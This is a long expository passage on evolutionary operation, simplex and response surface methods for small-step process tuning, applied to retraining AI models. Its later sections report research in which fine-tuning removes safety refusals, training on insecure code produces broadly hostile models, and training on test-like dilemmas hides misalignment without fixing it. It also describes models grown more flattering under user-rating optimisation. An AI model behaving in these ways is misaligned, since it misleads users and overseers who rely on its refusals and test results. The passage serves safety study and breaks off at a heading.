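In the worked example, the simplex reaches the best combination in the table on its fourth batch, whereas the factorial design used 25 batches. If −1, 0 and 1 stand for the low, current and high levels, the simplex starts with the corners (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where purity averages 69.2, 70.4 and 69.8. The worst of these is (−1, −1), so the fourth batch uses its mirror image, (1, 1), which is the best combination.

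The simplex method is fast because it relies on single batches. With a standard deviation of 1, the batches at 69.2 and 69.8 would come out in the wrong order about a third of the time, which could send the search in a worse direction. To guard against lucky results, Spendley and colleagues added a rule that staff remeasure any corner that survives in k + 1 successive simplexes. Even so, in Rutten's simulations, the simplex was the better method only when noise was low.

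The second move in the example matters more for safety. It replaces (−1, 1) with (3, −1), where the temperature is three times as far from its original value as any temperature the staff chose at the start. The second move is also longer, at 4.5 units compared with 2.8 for the first. Rutten points out that move lengths differ whenever the starting triangle has a right angle. With an equilateral triangle, every move has the same length, so an operator who needs to limit the size of each change should start with one.

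Staff can also keep a simplex search within known limits on the settings. If a reflection would land outside them, the procedure assigns that point an infinitely bad result without running it, and the search turns back. This works for limits that staff can specify in advance, such as a maximum temperature, but not for limits on the response that they would discover only by crossing them.

Nelder and Mead later changed the method so that the simplex stretches when results improve and shrinks when they don't. Their version became a standard tool for computer calculations, where a bad trial does no harm. Rutten advises against using it in full-scale production, because a large stretch may spoil the product and a shrunken simplex makes changes too small to detect against the noise.

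### Gains in working plants

Kvist and Thyregod describe a Danish biotechnology company that used EVOP on the fermentation of an industrial enzyme. The company varied the acidity, temperature and nutrient dose, and yield rose by 45%. Testing a full set of combinations would have required conditions to stay steady for longer than is possible in a biological process, so the staff split the batches into two blocks. The plant then had to stay stable for only four or five batches in a row.

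Rutten's survey covers other cases. In 1971 Hunter and Chacko described a chemical plant that tried to improve the optical density of polymer latex by changing the addition time, temperature and stirring rate. The staff found they could reach the required density in less time, and throughput rose by about 25%. Hulthén and Evertsson (2011) automated the method for a cone crusher, a rock-breaking machine whose best speed changes as its parts wear and the incoming material varies. They estimated a potential improvement of 5% to 20% over a fixed speed.

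These before-and-after figures come from plants where the method worked, and Rutten suspects that companies seldom publish their results unless academics are involved, so the figures can't show what a typical plant would gain. They do show that modest changes can add up to a large one, since no single step that kept the enzyme within specification is likely to have raised the yield by 45%. An operator should be cautious after a gain that large, because the process has changed a lot and evidence about the product's other properties at the old settings may no longer apply.

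A pet food factory provides an example of swapping settings. Holmes and Mergen, whose case Rutten recounts, used an automated version of EVOP to keep the moisture of baked pellets at the desired level by adjusting two oven temperatures. With no regular committee meeting, the software needed another way to notice that it was adjusting the wrong things. Their solution compares two estimates of the variance of n successive results:

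s² = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² / (n − 1)

q² = Σ(yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)² / (2(n − 1))

The variance estimate s² uses the distance of each result from the overall average ȳ, while q² uses only the difference between each result and the next. For pure noise the two are about equal. A slow trend inflates s² but has little effect on q². For the readings 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, for instance, s² is 2.5 and q² is 0.5.

After 18 hours the comparison showed that something other than the two temperatures was affecting the pellets. The investigators began adjusting two other settings instead, the pellets' moisture on entering the oven and the rate at which they passed through it, and brought the product back to the desired value. The cause was a rainstorm, which had raised the humidity and changed which settings mattered.

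### What the specification has to cover

EVOP offers real but narrow protection. Bacon (1967) describes it in *Application of EVOP and Other Optimization Techniques to Processing Plants* as a way to learn about possible improvements while the plant maintains the volume and uniform quality of its production. Quality here means meeting the specification. If a corner produces batches that fail it, staff see the failures in their ordinary inspections and can drop that corner before the next cycle, without having to explain why the batches failed.

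EVOP relies on the specification covering what matters. Suppose the higher temperature in the worked example also creates traces of a toxic by-product that nobody tests for. The committee sees purity rise and moves the centre, then sees purity rise again and moves the centre again. Smaller steps would only slow this down, and more cycles would make the committee more confident in its decision, because the evidence about purity is correct.

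A chatbot company that doesn't measure flattery is in the same position. If it uses users' ratings as the response variable, and people give higher ratings to a model that flatters them, the company will make the model more flattering in phase after phase without breaking a limit.

One remedy is to put more responses on the list and combine them in a way that doesn't let a good result make up for an unacceptable one. Rutten describes a method that Byun and Kim brought into EVOP in 2003. The analyst converts each response into a desirability between 0 and 1, and then takes the geometric mean,

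D = (d₁ × d₂ × … × dₙ)^(1/n).

If any one desirability is 0, D is 0 however good the others are, which is not true of a weighted sum. Rutten used a desirability index to tune a badminton-playing robot that had to save energy and still reach the shuttlecock in time. The tuned robot used 5% less energy than it did with the existing energy-saving controller.

The protection is also limited when harm takes a long time to appear. Rutten's list of features that make a process suitable for EVOP includes settling quickly after a change and having a response that staff can measure soon afterwards. A purity test takes little time compared with a phase of 25 batches. But if a product harms people only after months of use, the committee will have moved the centre several times before the first complaint arrives, and the complaint will concern settings the plant no longer uses.

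## Response surfaces, and the recorded limits of both methods

An EVOP committee learns which way to move the settings, but not how far the improvement will continue or where it will end. An analyst can estimate both by fitting an equation to the results. The response surface is the function that links the settings to the average response. With two settings, it resembles a landscape in which each location is a pair of settings and the height is the average response. *On the Experimental Attainment of Optimum Conditions* (Box and Wilson, 1951) introduced a way to find settings that improve the response without knowing the surface in advance. Statisticians now call this method response surface methodology, and EVOP is a simplified version of it for routine production.

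### Climbing on a fitted plane

The analyst runs a small factorial design around the current settings and fits a plane to the results,

ŷ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ,

where ŷ is the predicted response and the x's are the settings in coded units, with −1 for the low level, 0 for the centre and 1 for the high level. Each coefficient b is half the main effect of its setting. The direction of steepest ascent is the one in which the plane rises fastest. At a distance ρ from the centre, the highest point on the plane is at

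xᵢ = ρbᵢ / √(b₁² + b₂² + … + bₖ²),

so the analyst changes each setting in proportion to its coefficient.

NIST's *Single response*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives an example. A chemical process runs at 200°C with a reaction time of 200 minutes. An engineer tries 170°C and 230°C in combination with 150 and 250 minutes, repeats the centre point five times, and fits the yield, in per cent, as

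ŷ = 40.6 − 1.29x₁ + 11.14x₂,

where x₁ is temperature and x₂ is time. For ρ = 1, the formula gives a temperature 3.5°C lower and a reaction time 49.7 minutes longer. The engineer makes further runs along this line until the yield stops rising, then runs a new factorial design there to find a new direction.

The five centre runs used identical settings but gave yields between 29.7% and 48.3%. With that much noise, the standard error of each coefficient is about 3.7. The coefficient for time is three times its standard error, but the one for temperature is only about a third of its standard error. The engineer therefore has good reason to lengthen the reaction, but almost no reason to lower the temperature.

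### Fitting a curve near the peak

As the search nears a peak, the centre point starts to differ clearly from the average of the corners, and a plane no longer fits. The analyst then fits a quadratic,

ŷ = b₀ + Σbᵢxᵢ + Σbᵢᵢxᵢ² + Σbᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ,

in which the squared terms describe bends and the products describe interactions. Two levels and a centre point can reveal a bend but not which setting causes it. The usual remedy is a central composite design, which adds two points for each setting, one on either side of the centre. In the version with two settings that Rutten used, these points lie about 40% further out along their axis than the corners do. An operator who wants to locate the peak precisely therefore has to make some of the larger changes that EVOP avoids.

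To find the peak, the analyst looks for the point where the slope is zero in every direction. With one setting, this point is x = −b₁/(2b₁₁). With several settings, the analyst solves simultaneous equations, and the solution may be a valley or a saddle (a point where the surface rises in one direction and falls in another) instead of a peak.

The analyst should then make new runs at the predicted best settings. NIST's *Process Improvement* puts these confirmatory runs at the end of the analysis. They matter because the analyst has picked the highest point on the fitted curve, and errors in the fit affect where that point is, so the predicted peak is likely to be too high even when the quadratic is the right kind of curve.

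### The choice of units changes the direction

"Steepest" means the largest rise per unit of distance, and a distance that combines degrees with minutes depends on how many degrees count as much as a minute. The engineer sets this by choosing the low and high levels of each setting, because coding treats half the gap between them as one unit. If h is that half-gap and β is the response's slope per original unit, the coded coefficient is b = hβ. The recommended change in coded units is proportional to b. Multiplying by h converts it to original units, so the change in those units is proportional to h²β.

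In NIST's example, one coded unit is 30°C or 50 minutes, and the engineer cools the process by about 3.5°C for every 50 minutes added. If the temperature unit were 60°C, with the same underlying slopes, the engineer would cool it by about 14°C for the same added time. NIST notes that the two units give different paths, although both paths cool the process and lengthen the reaction. NIST recommends coding by the range of levels in the experiment, which gives everyone the same rule but leaves the choice of range to judgement.

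*Integration of Techniques in Process Development* (Box, 1991), a reprint of a paper more than thirty years old, lists how large a change is among the things that no statistical method settles. One experimenter regards a change of ten degrees as large, while another regards it as small. The problem is worse for an AI system because there is no agreed way to compare a change of ten words in a system prompt with a change of a tenth of a point in a reward signal.

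### Why extrapolation fails

A plane has no maximum, so the yield it predicts can rise past 100%. In NIST's example, each step of one coded unit along the path adds 11.2 percentage points to the predicted yield. The prediction is 74% after three steps and an impossible 108% after six, at 179°C and 498 minutes. Those settings are still within the plant's safety limits of 50 to 250°C and 150 to 500 minutes, so checking the limits would not have shown the engineer that the equation had failed.

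The data came from a small square around the starting point, where many different surfaces look nearly flat, so nobody can tell from the data which of those surfaces the plant is on. A quadratic also predicts badly far from the data, and often fails sooner than a straight line, because its squared terms dominate there. If a company fitted a straight line to a falling rate of harmful answers, the line would eventually predict a negative rate. Plants deal with this by making runs along the way and trusting the results over the equation, but each of those runs lies outside the tested region, and its product goes to customers.

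### More than one response

The analyst can fit a separate equation for each response. With two settings, NIST suggests drawing the contours of all the responses and looking for an area where every response is acceptable. With more settings, the analyst needs either a constraint or a single index.

Adding constraints means maximising one response while keeping the others within their limits, which changes the direction of the climb. When two responses conflict only mildly, protecting one can reduce the gain in the other only slightly. Suppose, with invented figures, that the coefficients of two settings are 3 and 1 for helpfulness and −1 and 2 for safety. Steepest ascent for helpfulness changes the settings in the ratio 3 to 1, which lowers safety. Changing them in the ratio 2 to 1 keeps safety unchanged, because 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0, and reduces the gain in helpfulness per unit of distance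 by only 1%.

The index is the overall desirability D from the last section, the geometric mean of a score for each response. In a common form, the score is 0 at or below a lowest acceptable value L, 1 at or above a target T, and

d = ((y − L)/(T − L))^w

in between, where w sets how strongly the score favours values near the target. Rutten's badminton robot shows what the method can do. With a stricter time limit in the index, the robot matched the best precision of its existing controllers and used 52% less energy than the controller that had achieved it.

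D enforces the minimum for each measure but allows trade-offs above it. Suppose an operator sets L at 99% and T at 100% for harmless answers, L at 60 and T at 90 for a helpfulness score, and w at 1 for both. Version A gives 99.8% harmless answers and scores 75 for helpfulness, so its desirabilities are 0.8 and 0.5 and D is 0.63. Version B gives 99.5% and scores 87, so its desirabilities are 0.5 and 0.9 and D is 0.67. Version B therefore has the higher D, although it gives two and a half times as many harmful answers.

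A constraint at 99% would also favour version B, and staying well above the limit would not count in a version's favour. Maximising under a constraint tends to push the settings up to the boundary, where a small measurement error can hide a violation. An operator who uses a constraint should require the lower end of the estimate's interval to meet the limit, as SafeOpt does.

### Noise and the price of small steps

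In EVOP, the standard error of a main effect after r cycles is s/√r, where s is the standard deviation of a single result. Suppose staff accept an effect as real when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, and want an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size Δ. This chance is called the power of the test. A normally distributed estimate has an 80% chance of exceeding a value 0.84 standard errors below its mean, so the true effect has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting Δ = 2.80s/√r gives

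r = 7.84(s/Δ)².

With two settings and a centre point, each cycle takes five runs.

| Effect, as a multiple of s | Cycles | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 160 |
| 0.25 | 126 | 630 |
| 0.1 | 784 | 3,920 |

On an even slope, halving the step quadruples the runs needed for each decision. It also doubles the number of decisions needed to cover the same distance, so the total number of runs increases eightfold. The second and third premises of the argument for small steps are therefore in tension.

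Rutten simulated this on a smooth hill with a single peak,

y = 200 − 128(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₖ²) + noise,

with each setting running from −1 to 1. Every search started at a height of about 84 and succeeded if it reached 190 within 51,200 runs. Rutten repeated each search 30 times for every combination of method, noise level, step size and number of settings. With two settings and a noise variance one-tenth that of the true response, EVOP needed a median of 60 runs when the step was 10% of a setting's range, 172 runs at 5% and 5,416 runs at 1%.

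The increase from 5% to 1% is about 31-fold, not the 125-fold expected from the reasoning above. The program needed fewer runs at least partly because it decided after every cycle instead of waiting for 80% power. Rutten found that EVOP did well even with a power of about 0.2, and that low power often led to the peak faster than high power. A wrong move does little harm on a smooth hill because the next phase can correct it. Deciding at low power is dangerous when the response must stay within a safety limit, because production may already have crossed the limit by the time the next phase reveals the mistake.

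### The number of settings

A full factorial design has 4 combinations for two settings, 256 for eight and 65,536 for sixteen. A fractional factorial design uses only a chosen subset of them. For three settings, the analyst can run four of the eight combinations, picking those where the code for the third setting equals the product of the codes for the other two. This halves the number of runs, but the analyst can no longer separate the main effect of the third setting from the interaction of the first two.

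Rutten's results with a 5% step compare the methods by median runs to success. The signal-to-noise ratio is the variance of the true response divided by the variance of the noise, so a ratio of 10 means more noise than a ratio of 100.

| Settings | Signal-to-noise ratio | EVOP, full factorial | EVOP, fractional | Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No noise | 64 | 32 | 34 |
| 4 | 100 | 144 | 116 | 833 (28 of 30 succeeded) |
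| 4 | 10 | 536 | 368 | None succeeded |
| 8 | No noise | 768 | 48 | 77 |
| 8 | 100 | 1,024 | 208 | None succeeded |
| 8 | 10 | 2,560 | 848 | None succeeded |
| 16 | 100 | Not tried | 448 | Not tried |
| 16 | 10 | Not tried | 8,640 | Not tried |

Without noise, the simplex needs far fewer measurements than the full factorial, but with eight settings, even modest noise makes the simplex fail every time. De Ketelaere, De Baerdemaeker and Rutten (2014), in *A comparison of Evolutionary Operation and Simplex for process improvement*, concluded that EVOP withstands noise better but eventually needs too many measurements for each step.

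The fractional design seems to solve that problem. With six settings, Rutten's full design of 64 runs has a 98% chance of detecting an effect as large as s, while the 8-run fraction has only a 9% chance. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, the fraction made more wrong moves but still reached the peak in 104 runs, compared with 320 for the full design. When noise was high, the fraction tended to stop further from the peak.

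The hill was an easy test, however, because Rutten left out interactions, which a fractional design can mistake for main effects. Rutten also cites a 1994 paper in which Mathur and colleagues warned that fractional designs are more likely to point the wrong way when the true response is not a straight line. The table therefore shows what sparse designs can save when settings act separately. It is weak evidence for AI systems, where a new line in a prompt may change the effect of an old one.

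Box gives the number of constants in a polynomial of degree d in k settings as (k + d)!/(k!d!), and any design needs at least that many observations to estimate them all. With ten settings, a plane has 11 constants and a quadratic has 66. With a thousand settings, a plane has 1,001 and a quadratic has 501,501.

### Bumps, drift and scale

Box invited readers to imagine a game in which they choose a method for exploring an unknown surface and he, as devil's advocate, chooses a surface to defeat it. He would answer steepest ascent with a surface that has many bumps, a second-order fit with an exponential curve, and a grid of trials with a flat plane that has a single point sticking out. He argued that experiments can still work because real investigators proceed in rounds and can change their method when the results surprise them. A second round can correct a failed search for higher yield,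 but it helps less if the single point is a rare disaster, which investigators might miss in every round or discover only by causing it.

On a bumpy surface, a search can also stop at a peak that is only the highest in its neighbourhood. *Response Surfaces*, a set of lecture notes, makes the same point about gradient ascent, the computer version of steepest ascent. Like SafeOpt, a search in small steps cannot cross a region of unacceptable results to reach a higher peak.

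Rutten tested the quadratic method by using it to find the lowest point of a surface with several dips, within a square with sides 2 units long. With 20 runs in a central composite design, the fitted quadratic always put the lowest point outside the square. When Rutten confined the answer to the square, it was always the same corner, 0.71 units from the true lowest point. With 20 runs spread evenly over the square, the median error of the same type of quadratic was between 0.06 and 0.17 units, depending on the noise. A Gaussian process, the flexible model that SafeOpt uses, reduced the median error to between 0.04 and 0.10. Most of the gain came from spreading out the runs, which a plant can do in a laboratory but rarely in production.

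Rutten therefore recommends finding the right region offline and using small steps only for the final adjustment. In a laboratory test, he looked for the combination of forces that made a bearing vibrate most. A model fitted to 25 widely spread trials gave the starting point, and ten EVOP phases then raised the measured vibration by another 7.5%. EVOP changed each force by less than 3% of its full range, so the wide search had already come close to the final settings.

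The peak can also move. Rutten's list of causes includes equipment warming up, machine wear, variable raw materials and sensors that drift. EVOP can follow a moving peak only if its decisions come fast enough. A plant that makes ten batches a day and needs 160 for each decision can change its temperature setting once every 16 days. If each change is 5°C, the plant can keep up with a drift of at most about 0.3°C a day. For processes that change over time, Rutten recommends low power and quick decisions, which again suits yield better than safety.

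A pilot plant's response surface can also differ in position and shape from the factory's because the equipment and surroundings are different. Computer models have a similar weakness when they leave out some of the real plant's variability. Small steps from the pilot settings can correct a modest shift. If the shift is large, the starting point may already be outside the safe operating envelope, where small steps offer no protection.

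### Why few factories used EVOP

Success stories were common before Hunter and Kittrell reviewed them in 1966, but published applications then became scarce. Lowe (1974), in *Evolutionary Operation in Action*, suggested reasons for the low uptake. By Rutten's account, supervisors would not accept a statistical test when they believed from experience that two numbers were not really different. They also refused any experiment that might produce substandard material or raise costs, and they usually asked for the smallest change that the instruments could measure. Such small changes made EVOP look useless, because detecting their effects could take more cycles than a plant could run. Two variants that Lowe had proposed in 1964 seem to have had no users.

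Hahn and Dershowitz surveyed companies in the same year. The most common reason companies gave for not using EVOP was reluctance to disturb a working process. Hahn and Dershowitz proposed active support from management as a remedy. Rutten adds that from the 1970s engineers turned to models based on physical laws.

Rutten also counted publications from 2000 to 2014 in a large database and found 37,135 on response surface methodology and 107 on EVOP. Some of the 107 are about numerical calculation, not factories. Companies seldom publish their factory experiments, so the count is a poor measure of factory use, but researchers had clearly paid little attention to experiments during production.

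Defenders of EVOP can reply that the method was held back by the equipment of the 1950s, when staff took measurements and worked out effects by hand. Sensors can now measure many products continuously and cheaply, and software can calculate the next move at once. Holmes and Holmes filed a patent for an automated version in 2002, and sparse designs make it practical to include more than three settings. These developments deal well with the labour and partly with the noise, but they do much less to reassure a supervisor who fears a bad batch. Full automation also removes the person most likely to notice something that is not in the data. NIST advises against automating the search so completely that the experimenter has no say in it. *Steepest Ascent and Ridge Analysis*, a textbook chapter, likewise recommends keeping a person involved at each stage of response surface work, whereas users of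 Bayesian optimisation usually intend it to run by itself.

### What large-scale AI traffic changes

A popular AI service collects far more observations than any chemical plant. Detecting an effect of one-hundredth of s takes 78,400 cycles, or 392,000 runs, by the formula above. A plant running ten batches a day would need more than a century. A service with a million conversations a day would need less than ten hours, provided it could score each conversation and the conversations were independent. A plant with one reactor has to run its combinations one after another, but a service can run all its versions at once and assign users to them at random, so a change in the public's mood affects every version equally.

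Traffic helps much less with the problem of having many settings. The 60 or more feature flags that the Codex team removed would allow over a quintillion combinations, too many to test them all. A fractional design could estimate the separate effect of every flag from a small share of the combinations, but that share could easily miss a harmful combination of three or four flags. For weights, even measuring the plane directly is impractical, because a model with a billion weights has a billion slopes, and a company would have to build and run more than a billion versions of the model to measure them all. Operators instead adjust a few features of the training, such as the reward signals, each of which changes many weights at once.

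More traffic also doesn't help with responses that nobody measures, such as flattery in the earlier examples, because a larger sample reduces the error only on the responses the company scores.

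## Whether a small change to the weights is a small change in behaviour

A company cannot measure a separate slope for each of a model's billions of weights, so it usually judges the size of a retraining by a simpler measure, such as the number of examples or how far the weights moved. The second premise of the argument for small steps is useful for weights only if one of these measures predicts how much behaviour changes.

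### Distance and direction

The usual measure of a weight change is Euclidean distance. If training changes the weights by Δ₁, Δ₂, …, Δₙ, the distance is

‖Δ‖ = √(Δ₁² + Δ₂² + … + Δₙ²).

In a model with 7 billion weights, changing every weight by 0.003 gives a Euclidean distance from the original weights of 0.003 × √7,000,000,000, or about 251. Changing a single weight by 251 gives the same distance, but nobody would expect the same effect on behaviour.

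Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, give a formula that includes direction. Close to a model that has already learned a skill well, such as refusing harmful requests, the loss of that skill is approximately

½ΔᵀFΔ,

where F is a matrix that describes how sharply the model's answers change in each direction. With only two directions this becomes ½(λ₁a² + λ₂b²), where a and b are the distances moved and λ₁ and λ₂ are the sensitivities. If λ₁ is 100 and λ₂ is 0.01, a step of length 1 costs 50 in the first direction and 0.005 in the second. Springer and colleagues estimated F for small language models and found that a few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity.

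The slope bound L from the argument for small steps has to cover the most sensitive direction, so an operator who respects it will reject many harmless changes. Reinforcement learning often instead limits how much each step changes the model's answers.

### The safety basin

The best evidence for the premise comes from experiments that add random noise to the weights. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights each: Vicuna, Mistral, LLaMA2 and LLaMA3. For each model they drew a random direction, scaled it to the size of the weights in each layer, and moved the weights along it in steps. At each step they gave the model 80 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and counted the answers that contained no refusal.

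Peng and colleagues added noise to the weights of four models. Within a certain distance of the original weights, the models kept refusing harmful requests as reliably as before, but beyond it, refusals disappeared almost at once. The researchers called the safe region the "safety basin" and found that larger models had wider ones. They also scored each model by its average safety over the surrounding region. LLaMA3 scored highest and Vicuna lowest, although all four complied with fewer than 3% of harmful requests with their original weights. A good test result at the current weights therefore doesn't show how far the weights can change before the model stops refusing reliably.

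Because the floor of the basin is flat, an operator also can't tell from the refusal rate how close a model is to the edge. The model might refuse 99% of harmful requests at the start, halfway to the edge and just before it. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, trace the flatness to pass-or-fail scoring. When they measured the probability a model gave to particular answers, the landscape was smooth. An operator who records the probability of a refusal might therefore see it fall before the refusal rate does.

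Chen and colleagues found basins for other abilities too. Qwen2.5-7B's safety score stayed perfect until the noise reached about 0.001 per weight, and its mathematics and general knowledge scores stayed constant up to 0.0015. Its coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.74 at 0.004 and to zero at 0.006. The 32-billion-weight version had a basin nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight version's, which is encouraging for larger models.

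### A guarantee that covers every direction

Chen and colleagues used the basin to derive a limit on the damage that any fine-tuning can do. The limit applies to a "smoothed" model, which adds fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to its weights. Let p be its average safety score before fine-tuning and D the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights. The score afterwards is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

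where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Averaging over the noise turns any cliff in the landscape into a slope of known steepness.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers used a σ of 0.003 and a p of at least 0.9. With these values, a fine-tuning distance of 0.001 guarantees a score of at least 0.83, and a distance of 0.003 guarantees at least 0.61. The guarantee falls to 0.02 at a distance of 0.01, which Chen and colleagues give as the radius of the guaranteed region, and real fine-tuning moves the weights much further than that.

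| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Distance moved | Multiple of the guaranteed radius |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on AdvBench | 0.071 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, low learning rate | 0.25 | 25 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 | 314 |
| The developer's own later version, Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 152 | 15,200 |

Alpaca is a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers. The learning rate sets how far each training update moves the weights.

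The guarantee is so narrow because it has to hold in the worst direction. When Chen and colleagues searched for that direction, the smallest step they tried destroyed every ability they measured. Fine-tuning usually does less damage, but how much less depends on the data. The direction of the developer's own update behaved much like a random one, while the basin was narrower in the Alpaca direction. In the direction of ten training steps on harmful data from AdvBench, safety collapsed quickly while mathematics, coding and general knowledge survived. Distance alone would have ranked these risks in the wrong order, because the developer's update moved the weights over 2,000 times as far as the AdvBench run.

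Adding random noise to the weights is a weak test of how fine-tuning will affect a model, because the noise spreads over all the weights. Springer and colleagues prove that a random step puts only about d/n of its squared length into any set of d directions out of n. Suppose that refusals depend on 100 directions out of 7 billion. A random step of length 251 then moves the model only 0.03 within those 100 directions. A fine-tuning step of length 0.25 along one of them is 1,000 times shorter but moves the model eight times as far within them.

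Fine-tuning improves a model on the training examples, but nothing in the procedure protects abilities that those examples don't exercise. Chen and colleagues argue that well-meant fine-tuning should do less harm than random noise because its purpose is to improve the model, but their own Alpaca result is evidence against this.

### A hundred harmless examples

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can undo safety training. In *Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety, even when users do not intend to!*, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. They also found that fine-tuning without any harmful data weakened safety. Chen and colleagues report that one pass over the Alpaca dataset raised an aligned model's rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%.

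In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects from less data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 100 randomly chosen Alpaca examples, using batches of 20 and five passes through the data, for a total of only 25 updates. They also prepared versions of each model with extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each version answered. LoRA is a common form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by restricting the update to a small number of directions in each layer.

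| Model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| With 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| With 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |
| With 256 safety examples | 0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 69.4 | 21.2 |
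| With 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 57.6 | 16.7 |

Extra safety training brought the initial rate down to zero, but it did little to protect the models from later fine-tuning of all their weights. The version of Llama trained on 256 safety examples ended up worse than the ordinary one. The initial rate of zero was therefore not a reliable sign of a large safety margin.

Unusually aggressive training might explain Llama's loss of safety, but not Qwen's. Guo and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues (2025), who attribute much of the loss of safety to aggressive training settings, and Llama's score on a test of general knowledge fell by almost 14 points. Qwen lost fewer than 5 points but still answered most harmful requests, so a company that checked only its fine-tuned Qwen's general knowledge would have noticed little change.

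Screening the data helps only partly. One earlier explanation was that a few unusual examples pull the weights directly against the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by training Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with the safety training in this way. Llama then answered 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples and 66.7% after training on examples chosen by a second method.

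The damage is easy to repair once someone notices it. Ten safety examples brought the rate back to 0% in a model trained on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 did the same in a model trained on 5,000. Without retraining, starting the model's reply with "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version of Llama with the most safety training. Guo and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests, but that this no longer leads it to refuse. They also copied the final layer's activations (the values it computes for a given request) from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing.

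Some models changed little. With LoRA, ordinary Qwen2.5-7B rose only from 7.3% to 9.1%, even after 5,000 examples. Springer and colleagues found a similar contrast between two smaller models, whose answers they scored from 1 (harmless) to 5. After LoRA training on 100 school mathematics problems, LLaMA-3.2-3B stayed at 1.1, while Qwen3-1.7B rose from 1.2 to 3.6. The same LoRA training was therefore safe for only one of the two models.

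### How damage can begin too slowly to notice

If refusals depend on only a few directions, most fine-tuning should at first move the weights in other directions. Springer and colleagues offer an explanation of why it can do damage anyway. Let g be the gradient of the training loss at the start, the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and let H describe how the gradient changes as the weights move. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by approximately

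−tg + ½t²Hg.

Suppose g has no component in the sensitive directions. The first term then does no harm, but the second may still have a component in those directions, because the path of training bends as the gradient changes. Movement in the sensitive directions then grows with t², and the harm grows with the square of that movement, so the harm grows with t⁴.

Under this law, doubling the training time multiplies the harm by 16. An operator who tests the model a quarter of the way through will find only 1/256 of the final harm, almost certainly too little to distinguish from noise. The slope is also lowest at the start, so a value of L estimated from the first few updates will be too low for later ones. Methods that only steer the first update away from sensitive directions have the same weakness.

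The fourth-power law is less certain than the measured rates of harmful answers, because it holds only early in training and only if the path bends towards the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues did not measure this bending, because doing so takes too much computation for language models. They calculated how far each finished update overlapped with the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, a larger overlap generally went with more harmful answers, but the relation was unclear for LoRA. They also describe the degradation as unavoidable, which is hard to reconcile with the result for LLaMA-3.2-3B, whose harmfulness score did not rise after LoRA training on mathematics or on summaries of conversations.

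### Training with effects that are too broad or too narrow

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to the training data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley and colleagues trained a model to write code with hidden security flaws that users hadn't asked for. The model then gave dangerous advice and hostile answers about humans when asked questions unrelated to code. A model trained on the same requests with secure code did not. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

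Chen and colleagues used the same two datasets, one of insecure code and one of secure code, to calculate two directions in the weights of Qwen2.5-7B. The safety basin was much narrower in the insecure-code direction than in the secure-code direction. When they measured general knowledge instead of safety, the basins were about equally wide in both directions. A change in the insecure-code direction can therefore move a model out of the safe region without reducing its general knowledge.

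Training on bad advice can have a similar effect. Springer and colleagues trained their two small models on poor medical or financial advice and then tested them on AdvBench.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | LLaMA-3.2-3B, LoRA | LLaMA-3.2-3B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.9 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.9 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
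| Openly harmful answers | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 4.5 |

Fine-tuning on the mathematics problems had not made LLaMA with LoRA harmful. Fine-tuning on the medical advice made it somewhat harmful, and the financial advice made it almost as harmful as openly harmful answers did. An operator therefore can't infer from one harmless fine-tuning run that the next run of the same kind will be harmless.

Training meant to improve safety can also change behaviour too little. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that training a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its tests reduced bad behaviour on that test but did not reduce misalignment on separate audits. The training therefore made problems harder to detect without making the model much safer. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, did improve behaviour in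 situations very different from the training.

The dilemma training result is also a reason to be cautious about repairing a model with ten safety examples. Guo and colleagues showed that such a repair restores refusals on a standard benchmark. But if an operator trains on requests that resemble its own evaluation, recovering the old score is weak evidence that the rest of the old behaviour has returned.

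### Anchoring the update

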